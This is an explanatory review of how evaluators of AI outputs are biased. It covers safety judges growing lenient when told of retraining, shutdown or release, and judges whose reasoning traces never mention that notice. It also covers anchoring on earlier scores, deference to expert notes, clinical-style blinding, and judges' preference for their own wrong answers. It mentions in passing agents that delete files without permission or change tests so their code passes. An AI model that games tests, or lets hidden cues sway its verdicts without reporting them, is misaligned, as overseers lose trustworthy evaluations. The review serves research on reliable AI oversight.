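The experiment used 1,520 responses fixed in advance, with equal numbers of sound answers, subtly harmful answers, refusals and openly harmful answers. The prompts came from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and a general quality benchmark, MT-Bench. Each judge marked every response safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions, producing 18,240 verdicts in total. One set was neutral, and the others added a short notice that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to release to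 millions of users.

The largest shift on the safety benchmarks came from the reasoning judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. It flagged 33.1% of the subtly harmful HarmBench answers under neutral instructions and 23.3% under the release notice. Gupta and colleagues predicted the opposite, since the prospect of releasing an unsafe model to millions of people should make a judge stricter.

Verdicts on ambiguous answers changed most. Averaged over the three judges and three notices, the share of HarmBench answers flagged fell by 5.9 points for subtly harmful answers and 2.2 points for openly harmful ones. Leniency sometimes improved the verdicts. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly flagged 10% of the sound HarmBench answers under neutral instructions and 7.3% under each notice.

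Gupta and colleagues support the general claim of leniency with a count. The two safety benchmarks give 72 combinations, or cells, of judge, response type, notice and benchmark. They count 58 cells as lenient and put the probability of so many by chance below 0.001. But that count includes cells with no change. The detailed results give this breakdown:

| Benchmark | More lenient | Unchanged | Stricter |
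|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 |
| Total | 46 | 10 | 16 |

So 56 cells, not 58, are at or below zero. Six of the ten unchanged cells could not have become more lenient, because Qwen2.5 had flagged none of the refusals at baseline. Of the other 62 cells, 46 became more lenient, which is still far from an even split, but the test also assumes that the cells are independent. They are not, because each neutral result is the baseline for three cells, so one unusually strict baseline makes all three look lenient. Averaging the three notices for each baseline leaves 24 comparisons, of which 17 are more lenient, 5 are stricter and 2 are unchanged. A split at least that lopsided towards leniency would arise by chance about 0.8% of the time, and even this figure is too low because the three judges scored the same responses.

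The judges still tend towards leniency after this correction, but most of that tendency comes from HarmBench. WildGuard's split of 16 to 13 is nearly even. The count also excludes MT-Bench, where every judge became stricter on refusals under every notice.

The consequences may not have caused the leniency. The average shift was −3.0 points for retraining, −2.6 for shutdown and −3.0 for release, so it hardly depended on which consequence the notice described. The experiment had no control notice of similar length that mentioned no consequences. Any extra context about an evaluation might have had the same effect.

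The paper's most striking claim is that none of 4,560 reasoning traces mentioned the consequences. This is based on a keyword search, which would miss a paraphrase. The exact zero is also suspicious and may mean that the search failed to match text it should have matched, because the keywords include "production", "permanently" and "consequence", which a judge might easily use when discussing a harmful answer. The results table also accounts for only about 3,460 verdicts by this judge under the three notices. If the search worked, the lack of any mention is informative, because an average shift of nearly 3 points implies that the notice decided roughly a hundred verdicts, and a judge that fully reported its reasons would have mentioned the notice in those.

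### Earlier scores

In an automated pipeline, a judge may see an earlier judge's score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt gave no history, another said that the text was a revision, and a third added an attempt number and an earlier score drawn at random from below the pass mark.

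Compared with no history, the third version lowered the average score by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, and lowered their pass rates by 22 and 14 percentage points. Seven of the eight judges gave reliably lower scores. The average effect was about 0.3 points for summaries, stories and factual answers, but only 0.05 for code reviews.

GPT-4.1's average score for one creative-writing text fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when the prompt included any of four low earlier scores, and the value of the earlier score made almost no difference. Anchoring usually pulls an estimate towards the number shown, so an earlier score of 1.0 should lower the new score more than one of 3.9. On a summary, lower earlier scores did produce lower new ones. The prompt with the score also contained an attempt number, and no version included an irrelevant number as a control, so the earlier score may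 not explain the whole fall.

Asking GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion before scoring the summary widened the gap between scores with and without the history from 0.43 to 0.63. With a warning to disregard the history, the gap was 0.46. These figures come from a single text.

Kapetanovic and colleagues then used 441 messages from a company's compliance system, with human labels as the correct answers. An earlier classifier had misjudged 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors without history and 11.3% when it saw the classifier's wrong label. On the other 219 messages, a false label cut its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. Here the warning worked, and accuracy was 74.4% with or without the false label, so whether a warning protects a judge evidently depends on the task.

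### The balance of verdicts in the examples

Developers often include worked examples with verdicts in a judge's instructions. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) varied how many of four examples ended in acceptance. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. It judged the same 200 answers from each of two benchmarks with every set of examples. Two people also labelled these answers independently, and another AI model settled their disagreements.

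| Examples that end in acceptance | Accepted on NExT-QA | Accepted on MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 of 4, first set | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 of 4, second set | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

With three accepting examples, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points above the human consensus on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. On NExT-QA, the judge wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7. Three rejecting examples did not lower the rate by a similar amount. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards acceptance, which rejecting examples had to overcome first.

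This result comes from one small judge, and the only set with three accepting examples also had a different mix of question types. Still, the error is easy to make, because developers tend to pick good answers as examples. Reading explanations could not have revealed it, because the judge gave none. Its verdict was whichever of "yes" and "no" it assigned the higher probability.

### Telling evaluators that a model is deceptive

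No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling evaluators that a model is deceptive or misaligned changes how they score identical outputs. For AI judges, the stakes experiment is the closest evidence on how beliefs about the evaluated model affect scores, but its notices described the model's future rather than its honesty.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested how judges respond to suspicion about a piece of work instead of a model. Four judges evaluated AI agents on tasks such as migrating a database, and could use tools to inspect the result. Automatic checks established the right verdict. Each judge evaluated a run three times and took the majority verdict. It then repeated this with a note saying that an expert had already reviewed the run. The note could be true or false, but it always contradicted the judge's first verdict.

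The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been right, depending on the judge and the dataset. On four of the five datasets, notes that reported failure did more damage than notes that reported success. A warning about a model might therefore distort the scores of good work more than reassurance distorts the scores of bad work, though an expert's finding about one task is more specific than a claim about a model's character.

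The two Claude judges left more evidence of the note's influence than the others did. A panel of AI models classified 67% of one judge's harmful reversals and 75% of the other's as cases where the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then adopted the note's verdict. A reader who compared the judge's findings with its verdict could notice the contradiction.

One line telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 not to defer to earlier reviews cut its harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. The share of wrong verdicts that the notes corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%. But the notes always contradicted the judge, so they were right whenever the judge was wrong, and blind deference would have corrected every error. Brown and colleagues attribute only about a third of the corrections to better investigation.

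Experiments on people come closer to the missing test because they vary what evaluators are told about an AI, but the evaluators don't all see the same replies. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) told people that the same conversational AI had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Believing that it had caring motives made people see it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. But MIT News reported that the descriptions also changed how people talked to the AI, which changed its replies.

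In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk about a personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their moral trust in it by 0.18 standard deviations. A stronger banner, which added that this could harm relationships and well-being, lowered moral trust by 0.16 and ratings of response quality by 0.14. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The conversations were live here too, so the replies differed between participants.

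*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports a larger effect from an interface that points out an AI's manipulative tactics. People who used it rated the AI's good intentions 3.51 on average, against 5.02 in the control group, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations. But the AI was manipulative, so the lower rating may simply have been more accurate.

A warning about deception would probably lower people's scores, but these experiments can't show by how much for the same text. Measuring that would require keeping the outputs fixed and swapping the warning for a neutral notice of equal length.

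## Hiding the source from the evaluator

Telling a judge to ignore a cue works on some tasks and fails on others. Blinding makes such instructions unnecessary, because the evaluator doesn't see the cue before scoring. Medical researchers have treated blinding as standard practice since about 1950, so clinical trials offer detailed procedures and measurements of what happens without blinding. In a trial, the evaluator is an outcome assessor, who might judge whether a wound has healed without knowing which treatment the patient received.

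### The procedure

Adapted to AI outputs, the procedure has six steps:

1. Give the key, a file recording which model wrote each output, to one person or program. The keyholder prepares the outputs but doesn't run the scoring, and whoever runs the scoring can't open the key.
2. Remove model names and self-identification from the text. "As Claude, made by Anthropic, I can't browse the web" becomes "I can't browse the web". The search should also cover product names, sign-offs and stated training dates. Edit only self-references, because deleting every "OpenAI" would ruin an answer to a question about OpenAI. Deleting a phrase is usually better than inserting a placeholder, which acts as a label if only some outputs have one.
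3. Strip the metadata, such as file names, timestamps, response times and costs, and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model and often names it. If the system prompt also set requirements, such as a word limit, restate them in the same neutral words for every model.
4. Give each output its own random code. With one code per model, a human rater who had read fifty answers from "Model A" would start to expect a certain standard from it.
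5. Withhold earlier scores, the fact that a text is a revision, the result the developer hopes for and the consequences of a low score. Start a new conversation with an AI judge for each item, so that it can't see its own earlier verdicts.
6. Lock the scores before anyone matches them to the key. Log every leak, and have a fresh evaluator score a cleaned copy of the affected output.

Leaks are common enough that trials plan for them. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reviewed 52 trials in which patients usually knew their treatment and could reveal it. Of the 44 trials with blinded assessors, 27 explained how they kept them blind, and 11 of those described only one method. The most common method, used in 16 trials, was to make patients less likely to disclose their treatment, usually by asking them not to mention it.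 Eleven trials had a way to restore blinding after a leak, usually by bringing in a new assessor. Two of them recorded the assessments so that a new assessor could rate a masked recording.

An AI model asked not to name itself can still reveal its identity in passing, just as a patient can reveal which treatment they received. The setting can also break the blinding. An assessor who works in the same building as the therapists may see a patient arrive for a session. Similarly, an evaluator of AI outputs might notice that one model's answers always come first in the queue.

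### What editing cannot hide

Some outputs reveal their source in the part the evaluator has to judge. For example, the answer to the prompt "Which model are you?" is the model's name, so a developer can only check that answer separately, against a rule.

The source is harder to hide in an AI agent's tool trace, the record of the commands it ran and the results it got. Tool names, the format of the calls and habits such as running the tests after every edit can all point to one product. A developer can give the tools standard names, but the choice and order of actions are part of the work being judged. A trace rewritten to look generic might no longer show that the agent deleted a file without permission or changed a test to make its own code pass.

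A partial remedy is to split the judgment between two evaluators. One sees only the finished result, such as the repaired program, and scores it blind. The other sees the trace, with the tools renamed, and scores only the agent's conduct. Similarly, in one trial in O'Keeffe's review, a separate, unblinded researcher collected a measure that would have revealed the treatment. The evaluator's prior expectations can still affect the conduct score, so it should stay separate from the blind score.

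### Blinded and unblinded assessors of the same patients

The clinical counterpart of a label swap is to have blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, analysed 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, that did this for a yes-or-no outcome. They compared the verdicts using odds ratios. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of successes, and the odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. A value below 1 means that the treatment helps. The measure of bias was:

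ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio from unblinded assessors / odds ratio from blinded assessors

The pooled ratio was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. They recorded fewer failures than blinded assessors in both groups, but the difference was larger among patients who received the new treatment (35% fewer) than among controls (18% fewer).

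In the median trial, reclassifying just 3% of the patients would have removed the bias. Suppose a trial has 100 treated patients and 100 controls, and blinded assessors record 20 failures among the treated and 25 among the controls. The odds ratio is (20/80) / (25/75) = 0.75. Unblinded assessors give the same verdicts, except that they count six of the treated patients' failures as successes. The odds ratio becomes (14/86) / (25/75) = 0.49, which is 0.65 times the blinded one, so changing 3% of the verdicts has exaggerated the odds ratio by 35%. Six errors have such a large effect because the treated group had only five fewer failures than the controls, and the errors widened that gap to eleven.

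The 3% is a net figure. In the median trial, blinded and unblinded assessors disagreed about 22% of patients, but most of these disagreements cancelled out. If the assessors in the example disagreed about 38 more patients, half in each direction within each group, their agreement would fall from 97% to 78%, but neither odds ratio would change. The agreement rate is therefore a poor measure of bias.

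Developers who validate an AI judge by its agreement with other evaluators can miss a label effect large enough to change which model wins. Suppose a new model wins 510 of 1,000 blinded comparisons with an old one. If showing the source labels turns 30 of those wins into losses, the new model wins only 480 and looks worse than the old one, although 97% of the verdicts are the same.

Blinding a small sample is also an unreliable check on unblinded scores, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against it because such samples are too small. With 22% disagreement, the verdicts differ on 44 of 200 outputs. A net shift of six outputs, or 3%, means these 44 split 25 to 19, which could easily be chance. A 3% shift would reach two standard errors only with about 1,000 outputs.

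Assessors show a similar bias on rating scales, which are closer to preference scores. In 16 trials with 2,854 patients, blinded assessors found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations. Unblinded assessors put it 0.23 higher, an exaggeration of 68% (confidence interval 14% to 230%). The most biased trial used a scale with reported inter-rater agreement of 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

Extending the search to 2024 roughly doubled the evidence. Across 43 trials with yes-or-no outcomes or rating scales, the pooled ratio of odds ratios is 0.71 (0.55 to 0.92), an exaggeration of 29%. The bias was larger in industry-funded trials, where the ratio was 0.57, which suggests that a stake in the result matters. But the bias was not detectably related to how involved the assessor was in the trial, so that explanation is uncertain.

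### Comparisons between trials

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, found no such bias. Their study, MetaBLIND, covered 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, each of which pools trials on the same medical question, and compared trials with and without blinding within each meta-analysis. For blinding the assessors of subjective outcomes, the ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 across 397 trials (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18). For the most subjective outcomes it was 1.10, in the opposite direction from observer bias, but the interval was wide. Moustgaard and colleagues note that comparisons between trials in an earlier review, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* by Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), also showed little effect from blinding assessors. Hróbjartsson is an author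 of all three papers, so the conflicting results don't come from rival groups of researchers.

Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies of both kinds. These are their results for unblinded assessors of yes-or-no outcomes:

| Comparison | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% interval | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within trials | 83 | 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.92 | Moderate |
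| Between trials | 1,579 | 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.96 | Low |
| Between trials, adjusted for other differences | 397 | 1.04 | 0.88 to 1.22 | Very low |

The adjusted row, which seems to show that the bias disappears once researchers account for other differences between trials, almost certainly repeats MetaBLIND's result for assessors. It comes from a single study with the same numbers of meta-analyses and trials as that analysis.

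Comparing trials that blind their assessors with trials that don't can miss a real bias, because the two groups also differ in other ways. In MetaBLIND, the blinded trials were also more likely to have complete data and to prevent recruiting staff from knowing which group the next patient would join. Differences like these usually make the bias from not blinding look larger than it is, but others can hide it. Unblinded trials may accept a wider range of patients and check less strictly that they follow the treatment, which tends to reduce the benefit. For example, if the true odds ratio is 0.50 in the blinded trials and 0.70 in the unblinded ones, and unblinded assessors multiply it by 0.71, the unblinded trials will report 0.70 × 0.71 ≈ 0.50. Both groups then report the same odds ratio, so comparing them shows no bias.

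Misclassifying trials as blinded or unblinded also pulls the ratio towards 1. Blinding that fails partway through a trial has the same effect, because some of the supposedly blinded assessors then share the bias. The choice of trials also affects the result, because MetaBLIND could use only meta-analyses that contained both blinded and unblinded trials. This excludes fields where everyone blinds because they consider it essential.

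Comparisons within a trial avoid most of these problems because the patients are the same, but few trials use both kinds of assessor, and those that do may be unusual. None of the 21 trials in the 2012 review was free of all five possible confounders the researchers checked for. In one, a clinician examined patients' facial folds in person while the blinded evaluators looked at photographs. The results didn't clearly depend on such differences, but with so few trials, the differences could still account for part of the 36%.

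Comparisons within trials are better evidence of whether knowing the source changes a judgment, because the blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same thing. The average size of the effect is less certain, with estimates from 14% to 36%. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) also concluded that unblinded assessors substantially overestimate effects on subjective outcomes. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding as a safeguard until someone repeats their study.

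None of these averages can serve as a correction. Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn against using their 36% as one, because the bias depends on what the assessors in a particular trial hope for or expect. In a trial that compared oral and intravenous versions of a drug for an eye infection, the bias strongly favoured the older, intravenous treatment. An assessor who tries to be fair may also overcompensate. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (2021) states that no analytical technique can reliably correct for a lack of blinding afterwards. Developers are in a better position than doctors, because a text doesn't change between assessments and they can have it scored again without the label.

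### Checking that the blinding worked

After evaluators have recorded a score, researchers can ask them to guess the source or answer "don't know". Asking earlier would make them think about the source while judging. If there are two sources, random guesses will be right about half the time.

A blinding index condenses the answers into a number. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (2025) compares three such indices and starts from a table of true sources against guesses. The Bang index gives each source its own value:

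Bang index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

It is 1 if every guess is right, −1 if every guess is wrong, and 0 if right and wrong guesses balance. Suppose evaluators guess the authors of 100 texts by an AI and 100 by people:

| True source | Guessed AI | Guessed human | Don't know | Bang index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60 | 20 | 20 | (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.40 |
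| Human | 40 | 35 | 25 | (35 − 40) / 100 = −0.05 |

If c and w are the shares of correct and wrong guesses among n independent answers, the standard error of c − w is √((c + w − (c − w)²) / n). That gives 0.08 for the AI texts and 0.09 for the human ones, so only the guesses about the AI texts were right more often than chance would explain.

Either index can mislead on its own. If evaluators guessed "AI" every time, the index would be 1 for AI texts and −1 for human ones, even though the evaluators couldn't tell the two apart. *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network* (2026), a trial of chiropractic treatment, describes a similar pattern called wishful thinking, in which patients in both groups believe they received the real treatment. Adding the two indices solves the problem, because the sum is zero whenever the guesses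 don't depend on the true source. In the example, the sum is 0.35 with a standard error of 0.12, so the evaluators could partly tell the sources apart.

The chiropractic trial counts an index of 0.30 or less as successful blinding, which is too lenient for training scores. If nobody answers "don't know", an index of 0.30 means 65% of guesses are right. If a judge guesses this well for both AI and human texts, and takes 0.4 points off any text it guesses is AI-written, it will score AI texts on average 0.4 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.12 points lower than equally good human texts.

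The index also depends on how willing evaluators are to guess. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes of Imperfectly Blinded Controlled Clinical Trials* (2012) notes that "don't know" may reflect a wish to appear balanced rather than real ignorance. If the question's wording led half of those who guessed in the AI row to answer "don't know" instead, the counts would be 30, 10 and 60. The index would fall from 0.40 to 0.20 and pass the threshold, even though the evaluators knew as much as before.

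The older James index, which runs from 0 to 1, handles these answers worse. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (2024) points out that it reaches 1 both when everyone answers "don't know" and when everyone guesses wrong. Publishing the full table of guesses avoids both problems.

Correct guesses don't prove that the source leaked. O'Keeffe explains that assessors may assume that patients who did well received the treatment. Likewise, an evaluator who expects the newer model to write better answers will attribute the good answers to it, and will often be right if it is better. Researchers can test for a leak by checking the guesses among responses that received the same score. If the guesses are still right more often than chance, something besides perceived quality is probably revealing the source. O'Keeffe suggests relying on assessors' own reports of having learned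 which treatment a patient received. This avoids mistaking guesses based on outcomes for leaks, but misses cues the assessors didn't notice.

A blinding index of zero doesn't prove that expectations had no effect on the scores. Evaluators who guess at random may still mark down texts they wrongly believe an AI wrote. These errors cancel out in a comparison of two models' averages but remain in the individual scores that developers use for training.

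### What blinding costs

Blinding can withhold facts that an evaluator needs. An agent's statement that "all tests passed" deserves little trust if the agent couldn't run code, and a comparison of two phones deserves less trust if one phone's maker wrote it. The keyholder can pass on such facts without naming the model, for example by noting that the author couldn't run code. But each fact narrows down the possible sources. If only one model couldn't run code, the note identifies it.

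Giving each output its own code also hides patterns across outputs. If a model invents the same false citation in fifty answers, evaluators who see fifty different codes may treat the errors as unrelated. After the scores are locked, the keyholder can group the outputs by model and ask for a second review. The findings from that review should stay separate from the blind scores.

Hiding the model's name doesn't hide its writing style, and a judge that recognises the style can apply the same expectations the name would have raised.

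## When the evaluator recognises the author anyway

Hiding model names removes very little of AI judges' preference for their own work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without names and in random order. The researchers measured self-preference by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge:

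rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the judge that wrote the answer

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive value means that a model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. All eight judges had positive values, from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the average was 1.22. Claude Opus 5's value of 0.97 was below average but close to the highest it could have been, because the other judges already ranked its answers about second.

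On 200 of the questions, the judges also ranked the answers with names attached. The average bias was 1.24 places without names and 1.15 with them, so most of the bias doesn't depend on a visible name. The names may still have changed the rankings, because any effect of reputation that was the same for all eight judges would cancel out in this measure.

A model could rank its own answer higher because it recognises the text, or because the answer fits its tastes and opinions. For example, a model that rates a certain drug as the best treatment will recommend that drug, and will also favour any answer that recommends it, whoever wrote it.

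### How a text reveals its source

Style is the more obvious clue to which model wrote an output. Models differ enough in word choice and formatting that text classifiers fine-tuned on their outputs can tell them apart with very high accuracy, according to *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025). In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues found that suppressing surface cues and paraphrasing the outputs made attribution harder but left a substantial signal. They could even distinguish differently adapted versions of the same base model.

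A judge can also guess which answer is its own from the opinion expressed, without noticing anything about the style. Suppose a judge has answered B to a multiple-choice question and now sees two unlabelled answers, one arguing for B and one for C. If it would still answer B, it can guess that the answer arguing for B is its own.

### The self-recognition hypothesis

Self-recognition is an AI judge's ability to tell its own output from others without a label. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that it causes self-preference. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on news summaries. GPT-4 picked out its own summary from a pair 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fine-tuning on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. The better a version recognised its own summaries, the more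 it preferred them.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that this correlation doesn't prove the hypothesis. Causation could run the other way if a judge identifies whichever text it rates higher as its own. The researchers showed that fine-tuning hadn't simply improved the models' summaries, but this doesn't rule out reverse causation.

Later evidence from code suggests that judges often do just that. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, showed five models one program at a time and asked whether they had written it. They scored the replies by balanced accuracy:

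balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of its own programs a model claims + share of other programs it disowns)

A model that always says yes, or always says no, scores 50% on this measure. Scores ranged from 49% to 58% across three sets of problems. GPT-5 never claimed to have written any program, even the ones it had written.

The models' accuracy varied widely depending on the rival. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified its own program 84% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 but only 32% of the time against GPT-5, whose work it usually claimed as its own. Most models tended to claim the longer, better-documented program. Across 14 combinations of judge and rival, accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with how often the judge's own program was the longer one. Much of what looks like self-recognition in code is therefore a preference for visible features such as length. Only one of the five models was a flagship,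 so stronger models may do better.

### Replacing two words

A better test of the hypothesis is to make a text harder to recognise, a technique called authorship obfuscation, and see whether the preference falls. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 4,200 words. The questions have a human-made answer key, so the researchers didn't need another judge to decide which answer was better.

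Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek-V3, each answered 2,086 questions and gave a short reason for each answer. Each model then judged its own answers against the others', with each pair shown in both orders. Mahbub and Feng kept only pairs with exactly one correct answer, and only verdicts that stayed the same in both orders. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 73% of its comparisons, although that answer was correct in only 66%.

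Cases where the judge's own answer is wrong and its rival's is right are important because preferring its own answer is then definitely an error. In a separate conversation, Mahbub and Feng asked each judge which of the two answers it had written. Across about 6,700 of these cases, a judge saying it had written the wrong answer and preferring that answer had a correlation of 0.63. With that correlation, the two choices would match in about 82% of cases if judges claimed their own answer half the time and preferred it half the time.

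Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, then replaced two words in the judge's reason with synonyms. The chosen option and the rival's answer stayed the same. Judges now recognised their own wrong answers less often and chose the correct rival more often. Mahbub and Feng repeated the test with four more judges:

| Judge | Correct verdicts when its own answer is wrong | After two synonyms | Self-recognition | After two synonyms |
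|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

An improvement of 3 to 7 points is remarkable for a two-word change, but three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Mistral's result also fits the hypothesis poorly, because it improved the most even though it almost never recognised its own answers before the change and so had little recognition to lose.

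Clumsy synonyms could have produced the same result by making the answers worse. To check this, Mahbub and Feng gave the edited answers to judges that hadn't written them, and those judges' verdicts changed much less. They also hired 30 people to compare 500 answers before and after editing, without saying which version was which. Five people judged each pair, and their 2,500 choices showed no detectable difference in quality.

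These checks make worse quality an unlikely explanation, but they don't establish that recognition was the cause. Replacing words with another model's synonyms also makes a text less typical of what the judge would write, and a judge might favour familiar wording without identifying its author. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) treats this as a separate explanation and records how probable each response is under the judge's own model. Chae and colleagues argue against this explanation because they found no reliable self-preference without labels, even though a judge's own lists of story constraints should also have been the most familiar to it. But familiarity with a selection of ideas may matter less than familiarity with wording.

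The edit can also make a judge less accurate. When Mahbub and Feng included cases where the judge's own answer was right, overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. Both had become better at rejecting their own wrong answers, so they must also have rejected more of their right ones.

The results on code were similar. Two Llama models compared their own faulty solutions with correct ones by six other models. A third-party model then rewrote the Llama code in a different programming style, and Mahbub and Feng discarded any version whose output had changed. The judges' accuracy rose in 8 of the 12 judge-rival pairs and stayed the same in the other 4. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 22.7% to 54.5%, while its self-recognition barely changed, from 13.6% to 14.3%. These percentages are based on only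 about 22 cases, but together with Mistral's result they suggest that restyling can reduce the bias without reducing recognition.

### Giving both answers the judge's style

When Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer so that both answers read like the judge's own work, self-recognition and the preference for wrong answers both increased. The researchers had reasoned that if unfamiliar wording reduces the bias, making both answers equally familiar should reduce it further.

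The researchers think the judge fell back on its own opinion. If the judge had answered B and the rival C, paraphrasing made the wording alike, but one answer still argued for B and the other for C. The judge chose the answer it agreed with when asked which was better, and it could do the same when asked which it had written.

Mahbub and Feng compared the influence of wording and opinion by pairing the judge's wrong answer with a reason written by the rival, and the rival's correct answer with a reason written by the judge. The three larger judges became more likely to choose the correct answer, even though it contradicted their original one, while the two smaller judges became less likely to choose it.

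Wording can evidently outweigh a judge's opinion in larger models, but the test doesn't isolate style. The judge had to write a new argument for the correct option, and that argument may have been more convincing than the rival's. Human raters also checked the quality of only the synonyms, not the paraphrases. If the paraphrases lost some of the rival's evidence, that would explain part of the increased bias.

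### Judges that choose wrong answers because the question is hard

A judge that chooses its own wrong answer may be unable to tell that the answer is wrong. On a question it can't answer, a judge with no self-preference might choose at random and pick its own wrong answer half the time. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (ICML, 2026) that earlier studies counted many such errors as self-preference.

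Their evaluator-quality control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The correct answer it competes against stays the same:

excess self-preference = P(judge chooses its own wrong answer over the correct one) − P(judge chooses another model's wrong answer over the same correct one)

The researchers average this difference over all the questions the judge got wrong. If several other models also got a question wrong, the researchers use the average probability for those models' answers. On tasks without an answer key, such as translation, an answer counts as wrong if other AI models rated it below its rival.

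Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to reproductions of four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Mahbub and Feng. These are some of the results, with the middle column calculated from the other two:

| Judge and task | Chooses its own wrong answer | Chooses another model's wrong answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, QuALITY | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 points |
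| Llama 3.1 8B, QuALITY | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout, QuALITY | 35.3% | 28.8% | 6.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU (exam questions) | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU (exam questions) | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 points |

On average, the control reduced measured self-preference by 89.6%, and about half of the results remained statistically significant. The paper's abstract applies the 89.6% to those significant results, but its detailed results and conclusion support reading it as the average reduction in self-preference.

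The reduction varied widely between judges. The average is a mean of percentage reductions from separate experiments, and some of these exceed 100% because the judge preferred the other model's wrong answer to its own. Reductions above 100% for small judges therefore offset the bias that remained in larger ones. Qwen2.5 72B kept almost a third of its measured self-preference on the exam questions, and Llama 3.3 70B kept more than a third.

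The control weakens Mahbub and Feng's findings less than the average suggests. Self-preference on QuALITY disappeared only in the two small judges, and Mahbub and Feng had already found that harmful self-preference was a problem in the three larger models. Of those three, Roytburg and colleagues retested only Llama 4 Scout as a judge, and it still had a significant excess. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick have not been tested with the control.

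The control can also overcorrect. The substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. These substitutes had lost to the same rival but may still have been better than GPT-4's summaries, which would explain why GPT-4 chose them more often.

An excess above zero also doesn't prove self-recognition. Another model's wrong answer may argue for a different wrong option, and the judge can then prefer its own answer simply because it agrees with the conclusion. Roytburg and colleagues removed most of this ambiguity in a further check by using only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over maths, code and exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own version by 13.5 percentage points, Qwen2.5 32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5 72B by 7.9. The other eight judges showed no preference for their own version. Some larger models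 therefore seem to favour their own wording or reasoning even when the conclusion is the same, but AI judges in general do not.

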